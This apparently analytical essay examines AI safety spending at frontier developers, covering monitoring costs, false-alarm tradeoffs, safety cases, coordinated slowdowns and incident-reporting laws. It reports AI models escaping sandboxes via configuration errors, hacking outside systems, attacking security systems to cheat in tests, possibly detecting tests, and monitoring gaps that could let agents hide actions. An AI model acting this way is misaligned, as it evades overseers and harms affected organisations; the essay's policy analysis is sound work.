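In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training.

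Outside evaluators from METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. A company can spend 20% more on computing and still have gaps in its monitoring, so its spending is only a rough guide to how well protected it is.

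In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still described isolated environments, monitoring and other safeguards as part of how the company works. That is encouraging, but it came only four months after the breach and less than two after the second pause ended, and the drug companies that drifted back toward innovation after a serious error took years to do so. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer figure for the cost of its monitoring. A lower figure would be hard to interpret, because a drop from 20% to 10% could mean that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to run the same checks or was running fewer of them.

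The next budget contest may be about false alarms. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and said it would keep adjusting them to reduce interruptions. Suppose customers give a model a million tasks a day, 20 of which are harmful. A strict monitor stops 18 of those 20 and wrongly interrupts about 10,000 harmless tasks, or 1%. A looser monitor stops 12 and wrongly interrupts about 1,000.

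Loosening the monitor spares customers 9,000 interruptions a day, and the company will see fewer complaints within hours. It also lets through six more harmful tasks a day, which nobody may notice. If each interruption costs a customer $10, the change saves customers $90,000 a day, so it is worthwhile only if each extra harmful task does less than $15,000 of damage on average. The company can measure the interruptions fairly easily, but it would have to guess at the damage.

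### How AI differs from older hazardous industries

An airline or a chemical company can point to decades of operation, even if that record is weaker evidence than its managers think. An AI developer replaces its best model within months, so each model has only a short record. Ninety days without a catastrophe can rule out only a daily chance above about 3%, and at that rate a catastrophe within a year would be almost certain. The real risk may be far lower, but the record can't show that. This should at least make it harder for managers to cite a long quiet period to justify cuts.

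A developer might combine the records of its successive models, but each new model can bring a hazard that the last one didn't have. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July, while a few staff were using a new model trained for long tasks, it failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. NASA had a similar problem when it changed the foam on the shuttle's fuel tank, but that change came after more than 80 flights.

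Tests can partly make up for the missing record by making some safety gains visible before release. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave its models a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The previous model, running without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, tried this 56% of the time, and Astra never did. A manager can show a board a result like that much more easily than the benefit of a better-trained boiler crew.

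But zero attempts in a test have the same limits as zero accidents. If OpenAI ran 100 such tests and saw no attempts, it could rule out only a rate above about 3%. An AI model, unlike the mill's boiler, may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic warns in its policy that the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

Small incidents are much more common at AI developers than in older industries. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The accident people fear most, in which AI kills very large numbers of people or permanently escapes human control, has never happened. In the experiments with hidden gambles, people paid to avoid losses they saw often and neglected ones they had rarely or never seen. If managers at AI companies do the same, they will fund protection against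 break-ins more readily than protection against a catastrophe.

Some measures, such as isolating models from the internet, make a break-in less likely and might also stop a much more capable model from escaping, but nobody knows how closely the two risks are related. An AI developer can count its incidents, as the plant can count its standby crew's call-outs, but it has no good way to estimate how often an incident would become a catastrophe or what that would cost.

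Safety work at an AI company can also help sell the product, unlike the work of a standby crew at a chemical plant. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises the model as both the most intelligent and the most *aligned* in the world, where "aligned" means that it behaves as its developer intends. Customers who let a model handle their email or bank account want it to stay within its instructions. This kind of protection should do well in budget contests, like repairs that keep a nuclear reactor running. Customers have much less reason to pay for research on models that don't exist yet, or for monitoring of work they never see.

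AI developers are trying to borrow the *safety case* from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that a safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that is hard to predict.

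Under a rule like this, the people who want to continue a run would have to show that it is safe enough, and the safety team would no longer have to show that it is dangerous enough to stop. This would help where the evidence is as ambiguous as Anthropic's is on biology, but it would help less if the people who want the run also decide whether the argument is good enough. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, with oversight by a board committee.

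### Slowing down alone or together

Protection can lose a budget contest for good reasons, because delay can harm people too. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", which they say is speeding up scientific discovery, helping to find treatments for disease and improving defences against hackers. They add that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. If a model would help find a treatment, six more months of testing may leave patients waiting.

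Anthropic makes a different argument, based on safety itself, that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protection will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Whether a pause would make the world more dangerous depends on how many customers leave the careful developer and where they go.

Suppose a careful developer handles 40% of all AI use at a risk of 1 per unit of use, and its competitors handle the rest at a risk of 2. The average risk is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6. The careful developer then pauses to add protection, which halves the risk from its own models but sends half its customers to competitors. The average rises to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.7. If the competitors' risk is only 1.2, the same pause lowers the average from 1.12 to 1.06. A company that thinks highly of its own safety work will tend to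 assume that its competitors' models are much more dangerous, and therefore that pausing would increase the average risk.

OpenAI's slowdown shows that a leading developer can withstand a delay of a few weeks. It paused some of its training while Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, and OpenAI still released Astra 27 days after the warning. We can infer little from this about what would happen to a company that paused for a year.

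If all the leading developers slowed down together, none would lose customers to the others. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for this in September 2026. He and the head of Google DeepMind had already suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Anthropic's policy includes commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also supports "pacing the frontier" through collective action by developers, together with government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier.

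An agreement among developers to release products more slowly is the best answer to the problem of the two competing chemical plants. It would work only if each developer could check that the others were keeping to it, which is one reason to measure how they use their compute. Developers who make such an agreement may also be protecting their profits, so outsiders would want to see that the extra time went into safety work.

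Coordination would remove the disadvantage of slowing down first, but not the differences Reason described. Developers and governments would know what they were losing each month to the slowdown, but they wouldn't see any catastrophe it prevented. After two uneventful years, some of them would probably say that the danger had been exaggerated, as sceptics did after the year-2000 repairs.

Many people doubt that AI companies will slow down. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites critics who argue that financial incentives favour speed. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and Goldman Sachs expected companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years. President Trump has said that he won't slow AI down. Some critics also distrust the independent evaluators because these evaluators share investors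 and funders with the industry.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over his concerns about safety, told Mills that he doesn't believe anyone can safely scale up AI, and that the leading companies should stop using their computing power to improve their models. He has since given talks to employees of AI companies, who he says constantly ask themselves, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" Those who attend may be more worried than their colleagues. By contrast, Akshay Krishnaswamy of the software company Palantir thinks people can work out how to scale up AI safely, partly by using open models.

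### Whether reporting laws will make protection more visible

Governments have begun to require developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027. Some members of Congress stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after security incidents involving AI systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

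Reports could help developers learn from one another. In early August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company misconfigured a test and left the model with internet access. The following month OpenAI's research model got online through a configuration error. The two mistakes may have had little in common, but American airlines learned from their competitors' accidents, and AI developers might do the same if they get enough detail about what went wrong.

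How much the laws reveal will depend on what counts as an incident. A law that covers only deaths or very large losses would miss most of the events that led OpenAI to spend more on protection in 2026. It will also depend on whether the laws apply to unreleased models, because the breach in July happened during internal testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI complies with the Californian and European laws, covers models the company has released and only "in some cases" those it uses internally.

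A developer also can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI would have had nothing to report for the first week after the breach, and it found many of the other cases by going back to look for them. A competitor that monitored less would have fewer incidents to report and might appear safer. Fines for incidents could make this worse by giving developers a reason not to look. Waiving penalties for prompt reports, as American aviation does, would reduce this problem.

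Regulators could ask developers to publish both the share of their models' activity they monitor and the number of incidents they find. Ten incidents at a company that monitors everything would then look better than two at a company that monitors only a tenth of its models' activity. If that tenth is typical of the rest, the second company has probably had about 20.
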